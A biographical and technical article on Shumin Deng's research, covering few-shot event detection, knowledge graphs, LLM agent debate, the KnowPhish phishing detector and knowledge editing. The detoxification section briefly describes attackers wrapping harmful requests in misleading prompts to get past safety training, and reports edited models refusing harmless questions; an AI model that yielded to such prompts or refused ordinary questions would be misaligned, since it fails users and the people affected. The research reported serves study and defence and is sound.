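# Shumin Deng: her career and research, from knowledge graphs to controlling language models

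## Zhejiang University to 2022: finding events in text with few examples

Shumin Deng is a Chinese computer scientist whose research ranges from knowledge graphs to controlling large language models. Since April 2026 she has been a ZJU100 Young Professor in the College of Artificial Intelligence at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where she earned her doctorate.

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations. Its basic unit is the triple, such as (Hangzhou, locatedAt, China), an example from *Knowledge Graphs Meet Multi-Modal Learning* (2024). Google, Bing, Alexa and Siri all use such graphs. Many of the facts that could fill them exist only as prose. Information extraction turns this text into structured records of entities, relations and events. Much of Deng's early research concerns one part of it, event detection, which means finding the word that signals an event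 (the trigger) and naming the event's type. In "The couple wed in Hangzhou last spring", the trigger is "wed" and the type is Marry.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, or vector, for every word or word fragment, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that control these transformations are the model's parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The numbers that the layers compute are its activations, which change with the input. Deng's early systems used much smaller networks, but they also relied on the idea that sentences with similar meanings should have similar vectors.

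### Training and first papers

Deng studied software engineering at Xidian University from 2013 to 2017. According to her homepage, Huajun Chen supervised her doctorate at Zhejiang University's School of Computer Science and Technology. During her doctorate, she was a research intern in Alibaba's New Retail business group from May 2018 to June 2022, working on a knowledge graph for e-commerce. From August 2018 until 2022 she also interned at the Knowledge Engine Lab of AZFT, a joint institute of Alibaba and the university, where she worked on building and completing knowledge graphs.

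Deng began publishing with Ningyu Zhang in 2018, and Zhang was first author on all three of their papers that year. Zhang listed Alibaba as an affiliation in 2019 and Zhejiang University by 2021, and has co-authored most of Deng's papers since.

### Why a few examples are not enough

A conventional event detector learns from sentences in which annotators have marked the trigger and the event type. Some event types have far more of these sentences than others. In ACE-2005, a widely used corpus, about a quarter of the event types have fewer than 20 examples. FewEvent, a dataset that Deng and her co-authors later assembled, has 4,816 sentences for Attack and 30 for Riot. A network can fit 30 sentences by relying on coincidences, such as a city name that recurs in them, and then fail to detect riots in new sentences.

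New types of event are even harder to detect, because a detector with a fixed list of types cannot output a type outside the list. The usual remedy is to label more text and train the detector again. Researchers call a task low-resource when some of its classes have few or no labelled examples. They call it few-shot learning when there are a few examples and zero-shot learning when there are none.

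### Prototypes with a memory

*Meta-Learning with Dynamic-Memory-Based Prototypical Network for Few-Shot Event Detection* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) recast event detection as a few-shot problem. Deng is the first of six authors and Huajun Chen the last; the paper appeared at the WSDM conference in 2020. The network trains on many small exercises, each with a support set, which has a few labelled sentences for each of several event types, and a query set of sentences to classify. An exercise with five types and five examples of each is called "5-way-5-shot". The types in the test exercises never occur in training, so the network has to learn a way of comparing sentences that carries over to new types.

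The comparison builds on the prototypical network, which Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel introduced in 2017. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The average of the vectors for one event type is that type's prototype, and a new sentence goes to the type with the nearest prototype. If dₖ is the straight-line distance from the sentence to prototype k, the probability of type k among n types is

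P(k) = exp(−dₖ) / (exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−dₙ))

In an invented example where each vector has only two numbers, three Marry sentences lie at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3), so the Marry prototype is their average, (2, 4). Three Divorce sentences lie at (5, 1), (6, 2) and (7, 0), so the Divorce prototype is (6, 1). The encoder places "The couple wed in Hangzhou last spring" at (2, 1). This point is 3 from the Marry prototype and 4 from the Divorce prototype, so the formula gives Marry a probability of about 73%.

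When a prototype averages only three examples, one odd sentence can change the result. If the third Marry sentence were replaced with an oddly phrased one at (3, 9), the Marry prototype would move to (2, 6). That is 5 away from the sentence being classified, so the wedding would be misclassified as a divorce. With hundreds of examples, one odd sentence would hardly matter.

Deng and her co-authors tried to fix this with a dynamic memory network, a design from question-answering research that goes over the same material several times. Their system made three passes, with a vector called the memory carrying the result of each pass into the next. On each pass, the network weights every item by comparing it with a question vector and the current memory, then condenses the weighted items into a summary that it uses to update the memory. An item that received little weight on the first pass can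 gain weight on the second because the memory has changed.

It used this mechanism at two levels. Within a sentence, it weighted each word, in effect, by how likely the word was to be the trigger, so a likely trigger contributed more to the sentence's vector than the words around it. Within the support set, it determined how much each example sentence should contribute to the prototype. It re-encoded every example using the others of its type before forming the prototype. In the invented case, the hope is that the sentence at (3, 9) would then distort the Marry prototype less.

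No dataset for few-shot event detection existed, so the team built FewEvent. It holds 70,852 examples in 100 event subtypes, partly from ACE-2005 and another existing corpus, partly from automatically labelled text about subjects such as music, film and sport. Eighty subtypes served for training, ten for validation and ten for testing. The team crossed four sentence encoders with three ways of comparing sentences, including an older method, the matching network, that compares a new sentence with each example separately. In the 5-way-5-shot test the accuracies, in per cent, were:

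| Sentence encoder | Matching network | Plain prototypes | Prototypes with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (Bi-LSTM) | 58.48 | 62.72 | 63.78 |
| Convolutional | 60.04 | 64.89 | 66.87 |
| Self-attention | 64.32 | 68.79 | 71.58 |
| Dynamic memory | 67.18 | 72.43 | 73.86 |

The full system scored highest in this setting and the five others, but most of its lead came from the way it encoded sentences. With plain prototypes, replacing the convolutional encoder with the memory encoder raised accuracy by 7.5 points, and then adding memory to the prototypes raised it by another 1.4. In one setting, with the convolutional encoder and ten examples per type, adding memory to the prototypes lowered accuracy from 69.74% to 68.17%.

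Deng and colleagues also argued that the memory helps most when examples are fewest. They measured the advantage against the weakest system in each column, which makes the claim look stronger. Compared with plain prototypes using the same encoder, the gain in the five-type tests was smaller with five examples per type (1.43 points) than with fifteen (1.89), though in the ten-type tests it was slightly larger with five (2.37) than with fifteen (2.04). These figures better support their other claim, that the memory helps more when there are more types to tell apart.

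### OntoED: borrowing from related events

A prototypical network represents each event type separately, so thousands of sentences about attacks don't improve the Riot prototype, even though riots and attacks have much in common. *OntoED* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) linked the event types so that those with many examples could support the rest. Deng is the first of eight authors, she and Ningyu Zhang are marked as equal contributors, and Huajun Chen is the corresponding author.

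As before, OntoED starts by averaging the examples of each event type into a prototype. The encoder is now BERT, a language model that Google had pre-trained on large amounts of text. The system then looks for relations between events in the text, such as one event coming before another, causing it, or falling under the same broader heading. It applies these relations to the event types, so if a particular attack led to a particular sentencing, it adds the link (Attack, CAUSE, Sentence) to the graph. There are eight relations, counting inverses such as BEFORE and AFTER.

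Each relation r has its own matrix Mᵣ, a grid of learned numbers that converts the prototype of one type into a suggestion for the prototype of a type linked to it. The system adds up the suggestions from all the neighbours and mixes the sum with the type's own average:

new prototype = λ × own average + (1 − λ) × sum of (neighbour's prototype × Mᵣ)

The team set λ to 0.5, which gives a type's neighbours the same weight as its own examples. A type without any examples can still get a prototype from its neighbours. In one illustration from the paper, Be-Born is connected to the graph through Injure, which belongs to the same broader type.

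OntoED infers further links from rules. A cause precedes its effect, so CAUSE implies BEFORE. BEFORE is also transitive, so if sentencing comes before acquittal and acquittal before pardon, then sentencing comes before pardon. OntoED expresses such rules as conditions on the matrices. For a transitive relation, applying the matrix twice should give the same result as applying it once (M × M = M). For inverse relations, one matrix should undo the other, so that their product is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Both conditions apply to BEFORE, but they can both hold exactly only if its matrix is the identity, and the relation would then carry no information. Training only pushes the matrices towards these conditions, and OntoED uses the remaining gap to measure how far to trust an inferred link.

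To test the system, the team compiled another dataset, OntoEvent, with 60,546 examples in 100 subtypes and 3,804 relations between events. Two existing programs supplied the relations, so their errors passed into the graph. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of true events that the system finds). With the full training data, OntoED reached 74.92% in naming event types, compared with 72.83% for the best competing system.

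With 1% of the training data, it reached 44.98%, compared with 8.18% for plain prototypes and 11.25% for Deng's own memory network from the year before. Those gains combine the effects of linking event types and using BERT. RCEE, a rival that also uses BERT but treats event detection as reading comprehension and has no graph of event types, scored 42.58%. The linked types can therefore account for two or three points at most, and both scores had a reported spread of about two points either way. Much of the rest presumably comes from BERT. At 20% of the data, the lead over RCEE was 1.5 points.

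In the zero-shot test, where the system saw the event types but no example sentences, OntoED tied with an earlier method, ZSEE (43.06% against 43.02%), although the paper presents this as a best result. Removing parts of the system gave more persuasive evidence that the links helped. Without the inference rules, the F1 score fell by 10.9% on the full data, 15.9% in the few-shot test and 28.1% in the zero-shot test, so OntoED depended more on the links it had inferred when it had fewer examples.

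The links also caused mistakes. Robbery and Kidnapping are both crimes and both lead to arrests, so their neighbours in the graph pull their prototypes together and the system confuses them. A wrong relation between two events in the graph spreads to whole event types. Deng and colleagues reported both kinds of error, along with a simpler one that occurs when a sentence describes two event types at once, such as a sentence about an accident with dead and injured.

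### Graphs at Alibaba's scale

Rare classes were also a commercial problem. *AliCG* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a graph of concepts that Alibaba used in its UC Browser. Deng is third of eleven authors and one of three with equal credit. The graph groups things by what a person searching for them is likely to want, so a grill is a "barbecue tool" rather than just a "tool" like a wrench. The team extracted more than five million concepts from search logs, in which nearly 79% of concepts were rare. To find the rare ones, the team ran three different taggers on new text and added the labels on which the taggers agreed to the training data. The graph received more than 300 million requests a day. In a live comparison on the browser, which had over 400 million users, it raised the click-through rate by 5.1%.

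Deng is the first of fourteen authors on *Construction and Applications of Billion-Scale Pre-trained Multimodal Business Knowledge Graph* (2022). It presents OpenBG, a public graph built from Alibaba's business data, with 2.6 billion triples about more than 88 million entities. The accompanying competition attracted thousands of teams.

### What language models changed

In February 2022 Deng posted the first version of a survey of low-resource extraction, written with Yubo Ma, Ningyu Zhang, Yixin Cao and Bryan Hooi, and she kept revising it until December 2023. By then the survey divided the field into traditional neural methods and methods based on LLMs, each with its own finer classification. The revision also tested both kinds of method, using the LLMs of 2023. Carefully tuned language models of the older kind still performed best. Fine-tuning openly available LLMs looked promising, as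 did giving OpenAI's GPT models a few examples in the prompt, and the best choice depended on the task.

The scores of the memory network and OntoED are now of historical interest. Both systems choose from a list of event types by measuring distances, whereas an LLM can take a description of the wanted types in its instructions and write out the record as text. *A Survey of Generative Information Extraction*, presented in 2025 by Zhang, You and colleagues, attributes fundamental shifts in the field's techniques to the growth of models. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Information Extraction for Low-Resource Schemas*, contrasts the older extractors, which each handled one subtask with one fixed set of types and needed large annotated datasets, with LLMs, which can generalise across subtasks.

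Unlike a method that measures distance to a prototype, an LLM may invent a fact or produce fluent text that does not fit the required format. The survey *Large language models for generative information extraction* lists both among the open problems, along with the amount of computing required. Researchers still develop specialised extractors. In *Improved Single-Stage Event Extraction Model Based on Focal Loss and Gating Optimization*, Liu and Liang (2026) tested one on Chinese financial text, where it outperformed LC4EE, a method in which an LLM corrects the extracted events. This single comparison covers one way of using an LLM and does not show how the strongest current models would do on the same text. Deng worked on events a little longer, building a system called SPEECH after she moved to Singapore in October 2022.

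## Singapore from 2022: structured prediction, groups of agents and phishing detection

From October 2022 to January 2026, Deng was a research fellow in the Department of Computer Science at the National University of Singapore (NUS). Her homepage lists Bryan Hooi as her adviser, and he co-authored all the main papers in this section. On some papers she also listed as an affiliation the NUS-NCS Joint Laboratory for Cyber Security, which the university shares with NCS, a Singaporean technology company. She continued to work with Ningyu Zhang and Huajun Chen in Hangzhou on topics including knowledge editing, which means changing a trained model's answers about chosen facts.

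### SPEECH: predicting connected labels together

*SPEECH: Structured Prediction with Energy-Based Event-Centric Hyperspheres* (2023) continued the subject of her doctorate in her new post. dblp's *Shumin Deng* page lists her as the first of four authors, before Shengyu Mao, Ningyu Zhang and Hooi. OntoED had relied on other programs to find the relations between events, whereas SPEECH learns to predict triggers, event types and relations itself. It uses structured prediction, in which the output is a set of labels that depend on one another.

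SPEECH scores possible outputs with an energy function, which assigns a number to each pairing of an input and an output. A lower number means a better fit, so the system looks for the output with the lowest energy.

In the invented sentence "The army fired the general and promoted his deputy", the word "fired" could signal an attack or a dismissal. On its own it has an energy of 1.0 as Attack and 1.3 as Dismissal, so a system that labels each trigger separately would choose Attack, which has the lower energy. Labelling "promoted" as Promotion adds 0.5 in either case. A further term, which is lower when the two types fit together better, adds 1.0 for Attack with Promotion but only 0.2 for Dismissal with Promotion. The totals are 2.5 for Attack and 2.0 for Dismissal, so a system that compares totals correctly chooses Dismissal.

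Ten triggers with 100 possible types each allow 100¹⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. SPEECH builds on *Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2015), which avoids checking them all. These networks let each label take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains. The system can then start from a rough guess and adjust it in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the energy.

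The "hyperspheres" in the title are spheres in a space of many dimensions. SPEECH gives each event class a centre and a radius, rather than the single point used in a prototypical network. Sentences that describe the same type of event in different ways can then lie apart and still belong to the class.

SPEECH uses separate energy functions for words, sentences and whole documents to label triggers, classify the events in a sentence, and find relations such as cause or time order between events across a document. Deng and her co-authors tested it on MAVEN-ERE and on OntoEvent-Doc, a version of their OntoEvent dataset rebuilt around whole documents. They reported that it outperformed the competing systems in both event detection and relation extraction.

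### Groups of LLM agents

Much of Deng's other work in Singapore aimed to get better answers from LLMs without changing the models. In *Towards A Unified View of Answer Calibration for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared checking the steps of a model's solutions with taking a majority vote over ten solutions. They found that combining the two usually gave the most accurate answers.

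Another approach is to let several copies of a model discuss a problem. Each copy is an agent with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. In *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how such groups should work. Jintian Zhang is the first of the six authors. Deng is the last, and she and Ningyu Zhang are the corresponding authors.

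Each group had three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each agent was instructed to be either "easy-going" or "overconfident", which gave four kinds of group, from all easy-going to all overconfident. After giving their initial answers, the agents went through three rounds, each either debate or reflection, which allowed eight possible sequences. In a debate round, they read one another's answers and argued about them. In a reflection round, each agent reviewed only its own earlier answers.

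The groups worked on 50 school-level multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, 50 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, and a chess task in which they had to name a legal next move for a given piece. The table shows the published accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the four kinds of group. The last column shows the average number of tokens per problem across the three tasks. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge.

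| Order of rounds | MMLU | MATH | Chess | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, debate, debate | 68.1 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 3,950 |
| Debate, debate, reflect | 65.0 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 3,362 |
| Debate, reflect, debate | 55.8 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 3,252 |
| Debate, reflect, reflect | 59.1 | 37.6 | 51.1 | 2,753 |
| Reflect, debate, debate | 41.3 | 39.8 | 49.6 | 3,340 |
| Reflect, debate, reflect | 48.2 | 42.2 | 49.0 | 2,712 |
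| Reflect, reflect, debate | 55.7 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 2,808 |
| Reflect, reflect, reflect | 54.0 | 38.0 | 52.4 | 2,162 |

The order of debate and reflection mattered a lot on MMLU. A group of only easy-going agents scored 69.6% when it debated in all three rounds, but 34.4% when it reflected in the first round and debated in the next two. Zhang and colleagues concluded that groups do better when they start with debate or debate in most rounds. Their GPT-3.5 results support starting with debate much more strongly than debating in most rounds, because the worst order on MMLU also had two rounds of debate out of three.

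They also argued that some orders of debate and reflection beat continuous debate, the earlier method they used as a baseline, while using less text. On MMLU, replacing the last debate with reflection reduced the amount of text by 20%, but accuracy fell by three points. On MATH, the same change reduced the text by 11% and raised average accuracy by 0.4 points, which is less than one question out of 50. In chess, the agents that never read each other's answers had the highest average and used the least text.

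Adding more agents did not reliably help. Among groups of two to ten agents, odd-sized groups generally did better, possibly because they avoid tied votes. Three agents did about as well as five, seven or nine. Extending the discussion to as many as ten rounds changed little. Accuracy tended to fall when some agents debated while others reflected in the same round.

The personalities made no clear difference to accuracy either, although groups made up entirely of easy-going agents agreed more readily. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model's training had made it too agreeable to act overconfident. If so, the groups differed more in their instructions than in their characters, and the experiment cannot show whether character matters.

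### Does "conformity" fit software?

The agents often changed their answers to match those of other agents. In one case an agent began with the right answer, read two wrong ones with explanations, and switched. Zhang and colleagues called this conformity, and found that it became more common as the rounds went on. They judged it beneficial in GPT-3.5 and Qwen 72B, but harmful in Mixtral and two sizes of Llama 2.

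This contrast is hard to interpret because of how they judged conformity. They called it beneficial if more of the conforming agents ended up right than wrong, and they included agents that had been right all along. Conformity would therefore seem to help a model that usually answers correctly and harm a weaker one, even if agreement changed no answers. Comparing only the answers that conformity corrected with those it made wrong would separate its effect from the model's general ability.

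The word describes the pattern well enough, but in people it also suggests a motive. A person may go along with a group to be accepted, or because several other people's opinions are good evidence. An agent in these experiments had no standing in the group to protect. It received the other answers as added text in its input, and language models can be sensitive to such text even without a group. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), on which Deng is seventh of ten authors, found that mildly distracting material in the input can quickly make models fail on facts they had answered with perfect consistency.

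Agreement among copies of one model is also weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues named as a limitation that they did not mix different models in a group. Their accuracy figures come from the models of 2023 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Deng also worked on single agents, as fourth of ten authors on *KnowAgent* (Zhu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). The method gives an agent an explicit store of knowledge about possible actions to keep it from making impossible plans. It matched or beat earlier methods on a question-answering test and on tasks in a simulated household.

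### KnowPhish: a graph of brands against fake login pages

A phishing page imitates a company or public body to obtain a visitor's password. It can copy the logo, wording and layout, but it almost never runs on the real organisation's web domain. A reference-based detector therefore identifies the brand a page appears to belong to, looks up that brand's real domains, and flags the page if its domain is not among them. Since real domains seldom change, such a detector can be precise and can give a reason for its verdict, as *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) points out.

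But the detector must have information about the brand. Two leading systems, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, used a hand-made list of 277 brands and recognised them only by their logos. In *KnowPhish*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to remove both limits. Deng is third of the eight authors, who came from NUS and NCS.

They began by comparing two collections of phishing pages gathered about three years apart. Only 118 of the 391 brands in the newer collection also appeared in the older one, so a list of past targets soon goes out of date. But the targeted industries had hardly changed, with banks, telecoms companies and postal services still prominent. The team could therefore predict likely targets from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph containing triples such as (Bank of America, instance of, bank). A program collected every brand in the industries at risk. Wikidata gives some companies,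 such as the telecoms company Singtel, only a vague label like "business", so the program also took the brands with the most popular websites from these broad categories.

The result, KnowPhish, covers about 20,000 brands. For each one it stores logos, alternative names and legitimate domains, which the team supplemented using image searches and domain ownership records. It also uses links between parent companies and subsidiaries, so that a Meta logo on facebook.com isn't mistaken for fraud.

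The accompanying detector, KPD, combines this graph with an LLM. Suppose a page without a logo asks customers of DBS, a Singaporean bank, to log in:

1. The LLM reads the page's code and address and writes a summary, including the brand it thinks the page represents.
2. A smaller language model reads the summary and the code and decides whether the page is after login details. If not, KPD lets the page through.
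3. KPD looks for a known logo in a screenshot. Finding none, it takes the brand name from the summary and searches for it in the graph. The LLM may have written "DBS" or "DBS Bank", and the graph has both names.
4. KPD compares the page's domain with the bank's real ones and raises an alarm if it matches none of them.

The main test used 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 harmless ones. DynaPhish, in the table below, is an earlier system that looks up unfamiliar brands on the web while it examines a page.

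| Detector | Source of brands | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Original 277 | 40.16 | 99.16 | 0.25 |
| Phishpedia | DynaPhish | 37.16 | 89.50 | 10.92 |
| Phishpedia | KnowPhish | 72.80 | 98.27 | 0.22 |
| KPD | DynaPhish | 55.00 | 95.16 | 12.18 |
| KPD | KnowPhish | 86.90 | 97.84 | 2.02 |

Most of the improvement came from the graph. Giving Phishpedia the larger set of brands raised recall by nearly 33 points, and moving from Phishpedia to KPD, which also reads text, added 14 more. The choice of LLM had little effect on KPD's recall, which was 85.4% with Llama 2 7B and 86.3% with GPT-4, even though Llama 2 named the brand correctly in only 62% of a sample and GPT-4 in 85.5%. Li and colleagues found that many of the extra names GPT-4 got right were missing from the graph, so KPD could not use them. The comparison with DynaPhish is less conclusive,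 because they started DynaPhish with no brands and switched off its ability to interact with pages.

They also ran the detectors on 10,000 pages from web traffic in Singapore. KPD with KnowPhish raised 699 alarms, 681 of them correct. Phishpedia found 333 phishing pages with KnowPhish and 481 with DynaPhish, which was better at recognising obscure brands that Wikidata lacks. Nobody had labelled the whole sample, so the number of phishing pages that every detector missed is unknown. At least 6.8% of the pages were phishing. If phishing had been a tenth as common and KPD had made errors at the same rate, about one alarm in five would have been false.

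KPD missed 655 phishing pages in the main test. It could identify no brand on more than half of them. On another 30%, it did not detect that the page requested login details, and on the rest, the brand was missing from the graph. Many false alarms came from legitimate domains that the graph lacked, since ownership records were available for at most 27% of the popular domains the team checked. Reading text also gave attackers something new to manipulate. In the worst test with deliberately altered pages, the LLM's accuracy in naming the brand fell from 81% to 5%, and using GPT-4V, which could read the screenshot, raised it only to 60%.

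A follow-up, *PhishIntel*, was designed to make this kind of detection practical to deploy; Deng is sixth of its nine authors. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), led by Kangwei Liu, tests how well systems detect harmful content in Chinese; Deng was its last author and one of its three corresponding authors. She also co-wrote several tests of model and agent security with Hooi and others.

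## Editing, detoxifying and unlearning in language models, 2023–2025

An LLM's parameters stay fixed after training, so it may still name a former president as the current one long after an election, and retraining it is expensive. Knowledge editing is meant to correct such answers, or other chosen behaviours, while leaving the rest unchanged. Deng was a middle author on most of her editing papers with Ningyu Zhang's group.

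### What an edit should change

In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) defined the problem and ran ten methods through the same tests. Yunzhi Yao is the first of the eight authors and Deng the sixth. An edit consists of an input xₑ and a new answer yₑ that the model does not yet give. The edit's scope is the set of inputs it should affect, such as rewordings of the same question. If f is the original model, the edited model f′ should satisfy:

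f′(x) = yₑ when x is within the scope

f′(x) = f(x) when x is outside it

Suppose Australia moved its capital from Canberra to Perth. The edited question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the new answer is "Perth". Reliability is the share of edited questions that get the new answer. Generalization is the same measure for rewordings, such as "Which city is Australia's capital?" Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same, so the model should still answer "Wellington" when asked for the capital of New Zealand.

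Portability, which Yao and colleagues added, measures whether the model gets the consequences of an edit right. They tested it with questions that use another name for the subject ("the Commonwealth of Australia"), reverse the relation ("Perth is the capital of which country?"), or need a further step ("Which river runs through Australia's capital?"). The answer to the last should now be the Swan, which runs through Perth. The formula doesn't cover such a question, because the right answer is neither "Perth" nor the model's previous answer.

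Some editing methods do not change the model's parameters. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt along with examples of how to use it. SERAC stores the edits and passes questions about them to a second, usually smaller model.

Other methods change the parameters. Each layer of an LLM contains attention heads, which carry information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each word separately. ROME treats a matrix in one MLP as a memory, where a vector for the subject (the key) retrieves a vector of information about it (the value). For the invented edit, ROME finds the key for "Australia" and a value that makes the model answer "Perth". It then alters the matrix so that this key retrieves this value, while changing what other keys retrieve as little as possible. MEMIT spreads such changes over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once.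 MEND trains a second network to convert an ordinary training update into an edit.

These are some of the results, in per cent, for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Other name | Reversed | Further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 | 37.42 | 46.42 | 50.91 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 | 27.73 | 47.67 | 52.74 |
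| MEND | 98.15 | 97.66 | 97.39 | 42.45 | 0.00 | 11.34 |
| SERAC | 90.16 | 89.96 | 99.90 | 17.79 | 1.30 | 5.53 |
| IKE | 99.96 | 99.87 | 59.21 | 88.77 | 92.96 | 55.38 |

ROME scored almost perfectly on the first three measures but failed about half of the questions that needed a further step. IKE handled the consequences of an edit best, but the text it added to the prompt changed about 40% of the answers to unrelated questions.

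Tests usually reset the model after each edit. When Yao and colleagues let the edits accumulate, ROME still worked well after ten edits but had deteriorated after 100, and MEND had declined sharply after ten. SERAC, which leaves the original model unchanged, stayed stable.

### Wider tests and the critics

A longer overview, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), followed in January 2024. Deng is fifth of its 22 authors and one of five credited equally as first author. According to the paper's note on contributions, these five started and organised the research.

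Zhang and colleagues sorted the methods by whether they put new knowledge in an outside store or prompt, in a representation merged with the model's own, or in the parameters. They compared these groups to three phases of human learning, which they called recognition, association and mastery. The analogy is loose, because ROME belongs to the "mastery" group but its low portability shows that a model can have a fact in its parameters and still fail to reason with it.

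They also built KnowEdit, a benchmark of six datasets for inserting, changing and erasing knowledge, and tested eight methods on it with Llama 2 7B. The best overall was FT-M, which fine-tunes one MLP layer on the new answer. It made every edit successfully on a set of recent facts from Wikidata, with a portability of 65%. Erasing worked badly. ROME replaced 85% of the unwanted answers with "I don't know", but it also changed half of the answers it should have preserved.

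Other researchers then questioned the scores. Some editing tests use teacher forcing, giving the model the correct start of an answer before checking the next token. A model can then score well on an answer it would not have produced alone. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, made models generate answers unaided and found that methods that change parameters performed poorly. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports large gaps between the usual tests and more realistic ones, even after a single edit. On one common dataset, FT-M's reliability fell from 100% to 56.2%, ROME's from 96.4% to 74.1% and MEND's from 96.7% to 28.8%. The near-perfect scores in the earlier comparisons are therefore a poor guide to how often an edited model gives the new answer in ordinary use.

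Evidence that repeated edits damage models also grew. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) cites work reporting that editing at scale causes gradual and then catastrophic forgetting and can hurt general abilities. Zhang and colleagues had found little disruption on general tests, but they had made only five edits in a row.

One response was to improve how the matrix is changed. AlphaEdit, by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, restricts the change Δ so that Δ × k is zero for the keys k of facts that should stay. Adding Δ to the matrix then doesn't change what those keys retrieve. Keeping a model stable over a long series of edits was still a research problem in May 2026, when *More Edits, More Stable* appeared.

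He and colleagues instead favoured giving the model the new information as text and letting it reason from there. Zhang and colleagues had argued that text retrieved for a prompt is often irrelevant and that changing the parameters is more permanent, but they conceded that the side effects of such changes were not under control. Supplying text worked better for updating facts in the realistic tests. The case for changing parameters is stronger when the aim is to stop a model from doing something.

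### Detoxification with a single example

Detoxification means reducing a model's tendency to produce harmful text. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often get around it by putting the request inside a misleading prompt. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this tendency by editing the model. Mengru Wang is the first of the paper's ten authors and Deng is the fifth.

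Their benchmark, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts. It tests an edited model on the request used for the edit and on requests with a new question, a new attack prompt or both. A trained classifier labels each response as safe or unsafe with about 97% accuracy.

ROME needs a subject such as "Australia" to find the place to edit, but a harmful request may run to several sentences without a clear subject. The new method, DINM, starts from one request with a safe and an unsafe response. It runs both responses through the model and compares their vectors at every layer:

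chosen layer = the layer where the distance between h(safe) and h(unsafe) is largest

DINM then adjusts only the second matrix of that layer's MLP, over a few training steps. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one that falls as the model gives the safe response a higher probability and one that rises as its answer to an ordinary question moves away from the original. DINM also adds a sentence to every request telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable.

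Wang and colleagues compared DINM with two fine-tuning methods that used far more data. Supervised fine-tuning trains on safe responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, averaged over two tests, and the score on general-knowledge questions.

| Method | Llama 2: safe | Llama 2: knowledge | Mistral: safe | Mistral: knowledge |
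|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.93 | 55.15 | 47.96 | 51.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.30 | 54.63 | 87.53 | 10.25 |
| DPO | 84.20 | 50.14 | 93.70 | 6.12 |
| DINM | 92.20 | 51.62 | 97.12 | 42.88 |

DINM was the safest method on both models and preserved much more of Mistral's general knowledge than fine-tuning did. Part of the safety gain came from the added sentence, which in a separate test raised the average share of safe responses by itself from about 44% to 65% on Llama 2 and from 46% to 72% on Mistral. The edit without the sentence reached 82% and 80%, and the two together reached 89% and 97%. The choice of layer mattered more on Mistral, where editing a random layer reduced the average to 68%, than on Llama 2, where it was still 80%.

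The edited models sometimes refused harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, they tended to apologise and say they had no opinions. They also repeated sentences. Wang and colleagues described the refusals as overfitting to the one example and warned that changing parameters might bring unknown risks.

Wang and colleagues suggested that DINM partly erases "toxic regions" in the parameters, whereas fine-tuning only routes activations around them. Their evidence was that DINM reduced a measure of toxicity in the region by 2.72% and left the activations flowing into it unchanged. Those activations could not have changed, because DINM edits nothing before that region. A 2.72% reduction is also weak evidence that the method erased anything, and they themselves called the mechanism hypothetical. Steering, which instead alters activations while the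 model runs, became a larger part of Deng's later work.

### From knowledge circuits to CaKE

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), Yao, Zhang and colleagues looked for the connected components that together produce a fact, which they called its knowledge circuit. ROME and DINM, by contrast, both search for one place to edit. Deng is sixth of the paper's seven authors.

They treated the model as a network of connected attention heads and MLPs. To find the circuit for "The official language of France is French", they cut one connection at a time by setting its contribution to zero, then measured how much this lowered the log probability of "French". If the drop was below a threshold, they removed the connection permanently. The remaining connections formed the circuit.

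In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with less than a tenth of the connections kept over 70% of the model's performance on the facts used to find them. Random circuits of the same size scored zero. Results varied a lot by subject, and the circuit for the colours inside fruits got only 20% of the facts used to find it right. In the French example, one attention head responds to the word "language", and another, a "mover head", carries information from "France" to the end of the sentence. MLPs in the middle layers then help make "French" the leading answer.

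Studying circuits showed more clearly how edits go wrong. Yao and colleagues edited a model to change the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China. When they then asked for the currency of his home country, the model answered "China". Before the edit, the mover head had extracted the currency, but afterwards it extracted the newly edited word.

Other researchers have since used the idea to study hallucination, for example in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025). Yixin Ou and colleagues, including Deng as sixth of eight authors, traced how circuits develop as a model continues training.

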